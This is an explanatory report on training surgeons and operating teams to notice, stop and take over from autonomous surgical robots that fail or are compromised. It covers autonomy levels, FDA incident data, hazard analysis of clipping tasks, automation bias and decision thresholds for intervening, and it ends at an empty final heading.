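# Training surgeons to intervene when autonomous surgical robots fail or are compromised

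## Surgical robots that act on their own, and what can compromise them

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds and moves instruments or a camera inside a patient, or against the part of the body being operated on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first one, an arm that positioned a camera, in 1993. Most of today's robots still move only when a surgeon moves the controls. A smaller group carries out parts of operations itself, and research groups keep adding to what such robots can do. The usual safeguard is a surgeon who can step in. How well this works depends on how well the surgeon and the rest of the staff in the room are trained to notice that the robot has gone wrong, stop it, move it away from the patient and carry on without it.

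Most of the evidence on how to train surgeons to intervene comes from conventional robotic surgery, in which the surgeon controls every movement. Some comes from other fields, and little comes from autonomous surgery, so it matters which kind of machine each finding concerns.

### Who and what is in the room

The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, is the usual point of reference. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with it in 2025, according to company results cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon, called the console surgeon, sits at a console away from the operating table, looks at a three-dimensional picture from inside the patient and works two hand controls. Foot pedals switch the hand controls to the camera, or disengage them so that the surgeon can reposition the hands.

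A cart holds the robot's arms over the patient. The da Vinci Si, the model used for the research recordings described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has three arms for instruments and a fourth for the camera. Each instrument enters the body through a trocar, a short tube that the team places through the abdominal wall, and the arm pivots there to avoid levering against the tissue. Locking the arms to the trocars, called docking, physically joins the robot to the patient. Nobody can then get proper access to the abdomen until someone withdraws the instruments and moves the arms away.

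That someone is rarely the console surgeon, who is not wearing a sterile gown and gloves. The bedside team does it. The team includes an assistant who swaps instruments and applies suction, the nurses, and the anaesthetist, who looks after the patient's breathing and circulation and often has to work around the robot's arms. The arrangement differs for other robots. A surgeon using a bone-milling robot stands beside it at the table, and in telesurgery the console surgeon controls the robot over a network from another place.

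### How much the robot does itself

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, noting that such levels existed for road vehicles but not for medicine.

| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's hands, perhaps scaling the movement down | A surgeon operates from a da Vinci console |
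| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement while the surgeon steers continuously | The arm resists when the surgeon pushes an instrument towards a forbidden zone |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has started | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | The robot plans and mills the bone for a joint implant |
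| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation with no human | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 Yang and colleagues called science fiction |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the one that matters for training. Up to level 1, the surgeon has continuous control and can usually stop the instrument by not moving. At level 2, the surgeon starts the task and then monitors it while the robot carries it out. From this level on, the robot can have an autonomy failure, meaning a wrong, unsafe or missing action while it is performing a task itself. The surgeon may then need to perform a takeover, which means resuming control from a robot that was acting itself. Neither applies below level 2.

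Writers disagree about which level of autonomy some robots belong to. The bone-milling example at level 3 comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, whose scale starts at 1 and so puts the da Vinci at level 1 instead of 0. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place bone milling at level 4, reasoning that the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. That seems too high under Yang and colleagues' definitions, since the surgeon validates the plan before cutting starts and the robot makes no medical decisions itself. A hospital that sets its training requirements by level would need to specify whose classification it uses.

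### What hospitals use

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots. They classified 42 as having level 1 autonomy, four as level 2, three as level 3 and none higher. Their search ended in December 2023, so the count excludes the last three years of clearances. The count also doesn't measure how many hospitals use each robot.

The seven robots at levels 2 and 3 perform a range of tasks. The TSolution One plans a knee or hip replacement from the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete. Another robot harvests hair follicles, and a fourth positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies. The Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery, has automatic camera control, including a mode that follows the surgeon's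 eyes. The remaining two automate small movements, one of catheters and the other of a hand-held bone tool.

Very little of this is AI in the current sense. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, though manufacturers advertised it for three more. Gumbs and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the lasers used in eye surgery also follow a programmed sequence, cutting the flap and reshaping the cornea once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. Programmed robots are fairly predictable. They will probably fail more often because of a bad input, such as an error in matching the plan to the actual bone, than because of an unexpected decision.

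Soft tissue is harder for a robot to operate on autonomously because it moves, stretches and bleeds. In September, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments on da Vinci systems. Autonomous soft-tissue surgery is still limited to laboratory and animal experiments.

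### What is still research

Most research on robots that help surgeons autonomously concerns guiding the endoscope, the camera that shows the inside of the body. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of such robots, and about 70% dealt with this task. Researchers ran 62% of the evaluations on phantoms (artificial models of the body) and split the rest evenly between computer simulation and tissue outside the body. Results remain uneven even for this modest task. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, October 2026) reported preliminary phantom tests of a system that responds to spoken-style requests. The system succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, 80% of the time at finding or following an instrument tip, and half the time at levelling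 the horizon.

Kim, Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt at something harder in *SRT-H* (2025). They had a research version of the da Vinci carry out one phase of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. In that phase, the operator puts three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder, cuts the duct, then does the same to the gallbladder's artery. Hansen and colleagues divide this phase into 17 tasks.

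The system has an upper and a lower neural network. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI site, the upper network reads recent camera frames every three seconds and outputs a short instruction in English, either the next task or a correction such as moving one gripper to the right. The lower network turns the instruction into roughly two seconds of arm movement. Both learned by imitating more than 18,000 demonstrations that two research assistants without clinical posts recorded on 34 gallbladders. Some demonstrations began from deliberately bad positions so the networks would also learn to recover.

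The robot then completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, without human correction. This is an advance on earlier systems that sewed a few stitches, but a narrower one than much of the coverage implied. ZME Science wrote that the robot had removed the gallbladders, when it had only done the clipping and cutting. In the training recordings, people had already dissected the duct and artery free, a third arm held the organ still, and the team had left out about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as a crossed artery and duct, though surgeons cannot exclude patients for that reason. The robot also paused for a person to load clips and change tools, and it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

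Eight successes are also a small sample. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. Longer procedures require each task to be more reliable. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time.

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues let a learned system operate on live animals. Their robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, using electrosurgery (cutting with electric current). The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, told the system by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a protective limit in the arm's controller stopped the robot at the hand-over, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. Each of the robot's turns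 lasted about 15 to 34 seconds, including three to five seconds of live current, so a supervising surgeon would have had very little time to spot a mistake and act.

In July 2026, surgeons teleoperated two humanoid robots throughout gallbladder operations on live pigs, as UC San Diego explained in *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* and the American College of Surgeons repeated in *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026). Teleoperation is level 0 autonomy, whatever the robot's shape. Many readers probably still came away thinking that the robots operated by themselves. Curl's (2026) article was headlined *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, though the line directly beneath explained that skilled surgeons had controlled the movements remotely.

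### Four ways a robot becomes untrustworthy

A robot is compromised when the team can no longer trust its actions. The cause may be a fault in the machine, an error by its AI, a lost connection or an attack.

Mechanical and software faults, such as a worn cable, a failed sensor or a halted program, occur at every autonomy level. Typically the surgeon sees an arm stop and an error message appear. The fourth rabbit is a mild example, since the controller's limit was triggered before the arm had moved and the surgeon took over the operation. Designers want a fault to end this way, with the robot stopped in a safe state, such as holding still without pulling on tissue. A sensor that drifts without setting off an alarm is more dangerous, because the arm keeps working from a slightly wrong position.

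When the AI misreads the scene or chooses the wrong step, the hardware still works and the robot may show no error message. A video on the project page of *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier heading for both tubes when it should close on one. The upper network issued a correction and the robot recovered. A surgeon watching would have seen a smooth, purposeful movement, and could have recognised the mistake only by knowing the anatomy. In tests, the upper network judged correctly whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. If that rate held during an operation, with a judgement every three seconds, it would be wrong about once a minute, though most such errors evidently did no harm on the eight organs.

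Errors of this kind also tend to appear when the setting changes. Yee and colleagues trained a program to recognise the phase of the operation from video. On a cadaver, it jumped prematurely to the final phase, the cut, within a median of 10.6 seconds. In the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon set the phase by hand. A good accuracy score is also weak evidence of safety. As the researchers retrained more of the network that processes the camera image, its error on recorded demonstrations fell steadily, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

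The link between the console and the robot can fail, as can the link to the computer that runs the AI. If the video freezes while a surgeon in another city has the scissors open beside an artery, the surgeon cannot tell whether the instrument has stopped too, but the assistant at the table can. A level 0 robot should at least stop moving when it stops receiving commands. Unless its designers prevented it, a robot at level 2 or above could continue its task while the person meant to stop it can neither see nor intervene.

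Malicious interference means deliberately altering the robot's software, data or commands, or blocking the team from using it. It can be obvious, as when a ransom demand fills the screen, or hard to notice. If an intruder shifted a bone-milling plan by a few millimetres, for example, the display could look normal and the robot could report no error. The first sign would be the cutter removing bone the surgeon meant to keep. Gumbs and colleagues warn that an operating room whose machines learn from shared data is inherently exposed to interference.

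A surgeon can seldom tell the cause of a malfunction from its signs. A picture may freeze because of a loose cable, a crashed program or an attack, and an instrument may drift off target because of a bad sensor, a misread image or a forged command.

### What robotic surgeons learn now

Training for robotic surgery developed around level 0 machines. A surgeon new to the da Vinci usually begins with the manufacturer's online modules and a session on the machine itself, then does exercises on a virtual-reality simulator and often practises on an animal or a cadaver. The surgeon then assists at the bedside and performs a number of first cases under an experienced colleague before the hospital decides whether they may operate alone. Residents cover similar ground over several years. Other curricula are independent of any manufacturer. An American-led group of surgeons and educators drew up one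 of these, Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, in the early 2010s. It combines lectures, dexterity exercises and a module on team communication.

Robotic surgery training already includes some intervention. Trainees learn what the fault messages mean and how to undock at the end of a case. Courses commonly cover emergency undocking, which means rapidly removing the instruments and the robot from the patient, and conversion, which means switching to open or conventional keyhole surgery during an operation. It is much less certain how often whole teams rehearse either of them, and most of the training hours and testing generally focus on the console surgeon's dexterity.

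The larger gap is in training surgeons to take over from a robot. Trainees learn on level 0 robots, which do not act on their own, so the standard pathway has no exercise in which they must stop a robot that is moving by itself and will clip the wrong tube in two seconds. The pathway does not usually cover recognising a cyberattack either.

Automation may weaken the skills surgeons need to intervene. In 2017, Yang and colleagues expected that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline as robots took on more. Nordqvist's explanation is that residents build confidence on routine steps, which may be the first that robots take over. In some of the studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed, automatic camera assistance helped less experienced surgeons most, but these surgeons also have the least practice to fall back on when it fails.

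## Choosing which failures to train for

A drill takes a surgeon, an assistant, nurses and an anaesthetist away from patients, so a hospital can rehearse only a handful of failures. The large record of past failures is a good guide to broken instruments and robots that stop, but it contains very little about robots that choose the wrong action. To find those failures, a hospital has to go through the robot's tasks and work out what it could do wrong in each.

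### What the incident record contains

The FDA keeps a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) for reports of suspected device problems. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used a language-processing program to extract 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, nearly all with robots they controlled themselves. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The main types of fault were as follows (some reports fall under more than one).

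| Fault | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged instrument-tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instrument moved without a command, or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

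The faults that injured the most patients were different from those that stopped the most operations. System errors and video problems made up 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the conversions. This matters for choosing drills. Staff can catch many broken instruments by habit, and the review *When seconds matter* recommends inspecting the jaws each time an instrument comes out. When a console fails, several people must act together, which is hard to learn from a checklist alone.

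Some reports also describe what the team did badly. Alemzadeh and colleagues found inadequate experience with emergencies and poor troubleshooting among the recurring problems. In one report, an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon chose to have the camera worked by hand instead of converting, the operation became very long, and the patient was hurt. A scenario built from this report would test the decision to stop using the robot, which trainers would not think to test from the fault code alone.

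The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still calls this the most comprehensive analysis, but a newer one covers six times as many reports. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million operations. The reported rates were 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths and 21.8 conversions per 100,000 operations. The older analysis's figures work out to about 80, 8 and 45.

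### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using the database's reports to estimate rates, follow trends or compare devices, so they don't establish that robotic surgery has become about twice as safe. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals used each device.

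Only 2% of the 2000–2013 reports were voluntary. Manufacturers and distributors, which are legally required to report, filed the rest. But a manufacturer generally has to hear about an event from the hospital first, and reporting habits change. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the press began covering the robot's safety. Hsieh and Huang's finding that reported injuries were 30 times as frequent with the single-port da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models also calls for caution, because surgeons may use the SP for different operations and hospitals may report problems with a newer machine more diligently.

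Studies that count every operation are better for estimating frequency, though they disagree too:

- Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery*, found malfunctions in 53 of 678 operations (7.8%) at one Japanese hospital.
- Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, found problems in 15 of 544 chest operations (2.8%).
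- *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* gives 3.4% of 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance.
- Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and arrived at 1.0%.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what each group counted. Staff at Kizaki's hospital found 29 of the 47 instrument faults after the operation, and nearly all of those were damaged cables that had not affected the surgery.

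Reported rates of operations that could not continue as planned vary less. Paciotti also analysed the manufacturer's log of 1,835,192 procedures in 2022, and Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, reported the results. The robot issued at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of procedures, while teams abandoned 0.07% and converted 0.05%. Kizaki's hospital had one unrecoverable shutdown in 678 operations, or 0.15%. At the rates in the manufacturer's log, a hospital doing 300 robotic operations a year would see about seven with an alert but would abandon or convert only one roughly every three years, so many trainees would never see this happen. After the robot shut down, Kizaki's department began regular simulation training for conversion.

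### Why it says little about wrong decisions by AI

All of these studies mainly count faults in machinery, mostly in level 0 robots. Reports on hip replacement robots, some of which mill bone themselves, are similar. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, and 304 of them were hardware failures during surgery.

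More years of reports would not necessarily fix this. A system error enters the record because the robot detects a problem and displays a code. If an AI clips the wrong tube, the robot detects no problem, and the hospital may well record it as a surgical complication. Alemzadeh and colleagues cautioned that events without a device fault are less likely to reach the database. The category that sounds most relevant, movement without the surgeon's command, stops being useful at level 2 because the robot is supposed to move without a command.

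Laboratory tests can supply some of the missing frequencies. Rodriguez and colleagues found that their camera system levelled the horizon in only half of attempts, a figure a hospital could use in planning. For clipping, the *SRT-H* robot's eight successes on pig organs are too few for a hospital to score the frequency of a wrong clip with confidence.

### Working forwards from the robot's tasks

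Engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, to find failures that nobody has reported yet. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. For example, a surgical robot might locate the duct correctly and move accurately to that spot, but clip the wrong tissue because the assistant had shifted the gallbladder in the meantime.

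Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, applied the method to RAVEN II, a research robot at level 0. They started from the harms to prevent, such as a patient's death or injury, and three conditions that could lead to them: an arm moves to the wrong place or at the wrong speed or time, an arm collides with something or comes under strain, or the robot stops responding. They then mapped which part commands which, and what information comes back. Finally, they asked how each command could become unsafe.

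*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) has a useful list for this last step. A controller can cause harm by giving a command, failing to give it, giving it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues also included commands that the machine does not carry out. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a shorter version of the list to AI systems and ignores existing safeguards at this stage. That seems wise for a hospital too, because otherwise someone will cross a failure off the list, assuming the software prevents it.

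Many of the candidates the method produces will turn out to be harmless. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues tested 45 of their scenarios with 2,146 fault injections (deliberately introduced failures) in RAVEN II's software. Most either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it had fully logged the result. For each remaining candidate, trainers still need to ask what the team would see and what they could do about it in the time available.

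### An example: clipping the duct and artery

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on testing surgical robots' control programs in simulated video, defines success for each step. To place a clip, the left arm pulls on the gallbladder, the right arm brings the clip applier around the duct, and the applier closes and reopens, after which the clip must stay on. Two clips go on first and a third slightly above them, and the scissors must then cut between the second and third.

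Applying the STPA questions to "close the applier" and "close the scissors" quickly gives more failures than anyone could rehearse. The table below lists six of them, each scored from 1 to 5 for severity (from a short delay to death or permanent injury), frequency (from under one operation in 1,000 to over one in ten) and time to respond (from minutes to under two seconds). The scores are illustrative, and a hospital would need its own surgeons, nurses and engineers to set them for its robot.

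| Failure | What the team would see | Severity | Frequency | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applier closes across both duct and artery | A smooth approach with too much tissue between the jaws | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Scissors close before the clips are secure | Too few clips, then blood or bile | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Video freezes but the robot carries on | A still picture at the console, moving arms at the table | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
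| Applier closes with no clip in it | The jaws withdraw from a bare tube | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Applier opens before the clip locks | A crooked or sliding clip | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Robot clips and cuts the main bile duct | A normal-looking sequence on the wrong tube | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Multiplying scores like this is common in safety work, but critics object that it hides rare catastrophes, and they have a point here. Cutting the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, can mean major repair surgery and lasting illness. Yet this failure ranks last, below an empty clip applier, because it is supposedly rare and because the robot places three clips before it cuts, which gives the surgeon time to intervene.

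Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, but they are only rankings. A permanent injury is not two and a half times as bad as a delay with an empty applier. The frequency score also has the least evidence behind it. *SRT-H* excluded specimens with abnormal anatomy, where mistaking one tube for another is presumably most likely. Raising the frequency score for that mistake from 1 to 3 would triple its product to 30 and move it from last place to third.

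Still, a training group that ignored frequency altogether could fill its programme with whichever disasters its members find most vivid. A reasonable compromise is to sort by severity, keep every failure that scores 5 unless the manufacturer has made it practically impossible, and use the other two scores to choose among the rest. Rarity is also a weaker reason to leave out a drill than it seems, because staff can practise rare failures only in simulation, whereas they get practice with empty appliers in ordinary operations.

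On that basis, three scenarios cover most of the list:

1. **The wrong tube.** The robot approaches the main bile duct smoothly and without an alarm. A clip closing across both duct and artery tests the same skill, so it can serve as the easier version.
2. **The early cut.** The robot cuts the artery while a clip is not properly locked, and the surgeon has to deal with bleeding while the robot is still docked.
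3. **The frozen picture.** The console surgeon sees a still image while the arms keep moving, and the bedside team has to speak up and stop the robot.

The empty applier doesn't need a scenario of its own. Counting the clips before every cut should catch it.

### When training is the wrong answer

Some failures happen too fast for a surgeon to stop, however much they practise. Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, built a simulator that recreates events from the FDA's reports, because surgical training rarely used them. They noted that corrupted commands could make a robot's arm jump within a couple of milliseconds. The robot has to block such a command before the arm moves. A drill on the jump itself would mostly teach people to feel responsible for something they could not have prevented, though a team can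 still practise what to do afterwards.

The early cut is partly in this group. If the first warning is the scissors closing, the surgeon will usually be too late. A better design would make the robot wait for permission to cut. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten clinicians and engineers about a proposed robot that would need a physician's approval before every irreversible step. Nobody has built it, so there is no evidence on how well the approvals would work, and a surgeon who approves dozens of steps a day might stop looking carefully. But requiring approval would replace a two-second reaction with an unhurried check, which is much easier to teach.

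Other failures need both a repair and a trained team. In a safety notice about loose trocar mounts on da Vinci X and Xi robots, Intuitive allowed hospitals to keep using the machines. It told staff to inspect the mount if an instrument tip moved imprecisely or unexpectedly and, if the mount was loose, to stop using the arm until the company had serviced it. The frozen picture also needs both. The manufacturer should make the robot stop when it loses the video link, and hospitals should ask for proof of this before buying, but teams should still drill for a frozen picture in case the safeguard fails.

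The list will need revising as the robot changes. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) identifies common faults from operating-room recordings and the robot's service history, and a hospital could do the same with its own recordings and service history. For a robot that learns from data, each software update is another reason to review the tasks again, because an update can remove one error and introduce another that no incident report yet describes.

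## Recognising that the robot is wrong

To stop a robot from clipping the wrong tube, the surgeon has to spot the mistake from the picture alone, often within seconds, after watching the robot do the same step correctly many times. People in several other fields, including experts, do this kind of task badly. The closest experiment on surgeons suggests that they do too, though it used still images and no robot.

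### Why a surgeon can miss an error while watching

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People either follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Some of the clearest measurements of how wrong AI suggestions affect clinicians come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

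Overlooking what the machine missed can be just as serious. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed the cancer in 14. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39% when the AI missed the cancer and 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at those images.

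Looking at evidence of an error doesn't guarantee that a person will notice it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, including 11 who had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only the students who caught the error had slowed down over the contradictory readings. A surgeon could likewise look at the wrong tube without registering it, so an assessor shouldn't take gaze as proof of checking.

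Studies disagree about how strong automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) found a fairly small effect among 28 pathology experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. AI improved their performance overall, and the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement was 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern when a surgeon has only two seconds to decide.

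A second problem is that surgeons can lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This already happens to some extent in conventional robotic surgery. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes console surgeons becoming immersed in the picture and losing track of the table, the robot's arms and the team. In an international survey of gynaecological cancer surgeons, *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, 49 of 152 respondents agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their situation awareness compared with keyhole surgery. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. The bedside team can make up for some of what the console surgeon misses, but may also disengage when the robot leaves them less to do.

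Handing the task itself to a machine probably makes this worse. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis from outside surgery that found that as machines took on more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people's situation awareness and their performance on resuming manual control declined.

Attention also fades when there is little to do. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* reports that trained lifeguards become markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within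 ten minutes, whatever their experience. The robot that removed rabbits' appendices worked for at most 34 seconds at a time, which is probably too short for attention to fade much. A surgeon supervising a whole gallbladder operation would have to keep watch for much longer, more like a lifeguard.

High reliability also makes errors harder to recognise. Suppose a robot places six clips per gallbladder and misplaces one clip in 500. A surgeon would encounter an error about once in 83 operations, and would have good reason to check less carefully in between.

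### What 19 surgeons did with wrong suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons' judgement in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. They used 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, overlaid with mock-ups of AI suggestions for where to cut. According to a newsletter summary, STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%.

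If that accuracy figure covers only these two kinds of suggestion, about 160 of them were correct. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would then have scored about 69%, slightly better than the surgeons who used their judgement. On that assumption, the surgeons' review added little, though this doesn't justify accepting every suggestion, because a wrong cut does far more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

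Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates two possible reasons for a result like this. People may be unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or they may be able to tell but lean towards saying yes. The calculation converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, so 76.9% becomes 0.74 and 60.6% becomes 0.27. The difference, 0.47, is the sensitivity (here meaning the ability to discriminate, not the share of cancers found). A sensitivity of zero would mean the surgeons could not distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. A sensitivity of 2 would let an unbiased surgeon accept 84% of correct suggestions and reject 84% of wrong ones.

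The average of the two scores, 0.50, measures the surgeons' leaning. Zero would be neutral, so they leaned clearly towards accepting suggestions. Their sensitivity was also low, which is harder to fix than the leaning. The table shows what would happen if they became more suspicious without getting better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

| Surgeons' attitude | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected |
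|---|---|---|
| As observed | 39% | 23% |
| No leaning either way | 59% | 41% |
| Suspicious | 75% | 58% |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 79% |

To catch nine in ten wrong suggestions, these surgeons would have to reject about four in five good ones. Telling them to be more careful would mostly make them reject more suggestions of both kinds. To catch most wrong suggestions and still accept most good ones, they would need better evidence or more skill in reading it.

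These figures are rough. Even if every judgement were independent, the sensitivity could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and judgements by the same surgeon are not independent. Pooling also hides differences between surgeons. If one surgeon accepted 95% of correct suggestions and 74% of wrong ones, and another accepted 50% and 16%, each would have a sensitivity of about 1, but their pooled sensitivity would be only 0.72. The individual surgeons' sensitivities may therefore have been higher than 0.47.

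The experiment also differed from surgery in ways that could have made wrong suggestions harder or easier to spot. A still frame doesn't show how tissue moves when pulled, which surgeons use to tell structures apart. On the other hand, the surgeons had no patient to look after and no instrument already moving. Roughly three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate from a robot in use, and rarer errors might be easier to miss. The acceptance rates alone don't establish that the overlay caused the mistakes, since a surgeon might have chosen the same wrong line unaided. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a surgeon's review as a safeguard until someone has tested it with the actual robot.

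### How sure the surgeon needs to be

A surgeon who sees something odd has to decide whether it is odd enough to act on. Let *c* be the cost of a takeover that turns out to be unneeded, such as delay and an awkward change of hands. Let *L* be the cost of missing a real failure, and *p* the probability that the robot is failing. Leaving the robot alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, assuming that the takeover comes in time and prevents the harm. Taking over is the better choice when

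*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as an unneeded takeover, *c* is 1 and *L* is 20, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. When the possible injury is much worse than the interruption, the surgeon should take over even if the robot is probably fine, rather than wait to be sure.

The threshold depends on the situation. If a takeover would prevent only half the harm, the effective *L* is 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. If taking over is itself dangerous, for example because the robot is holding a bleeding vessel closed, *c* might be 5 and the threshold 20%.

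Weak evidence may not reach even a 5% threshold. Suppose the robot goes wrong on 1% of clips. The surgeons in the experiment by Morais and colleagues rejected wrong suggestions 1.7 times as often as correct ones, so a doubt that reliable would raise the probability of failure only from 1% to about 1.7%, which is too low to justify a takeover. It could justify a pause to look again, which does less harm. If a pause does a quarter as much harm as a takeover, and a second look would show whether the robot is wrong, the threshold for pausing is about 1.2%. Surgeons should therefore have a quick way to pause the robot in a safe state, and courses should teach that pausing is normal and needs little justification.

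### Simple rules for stopping

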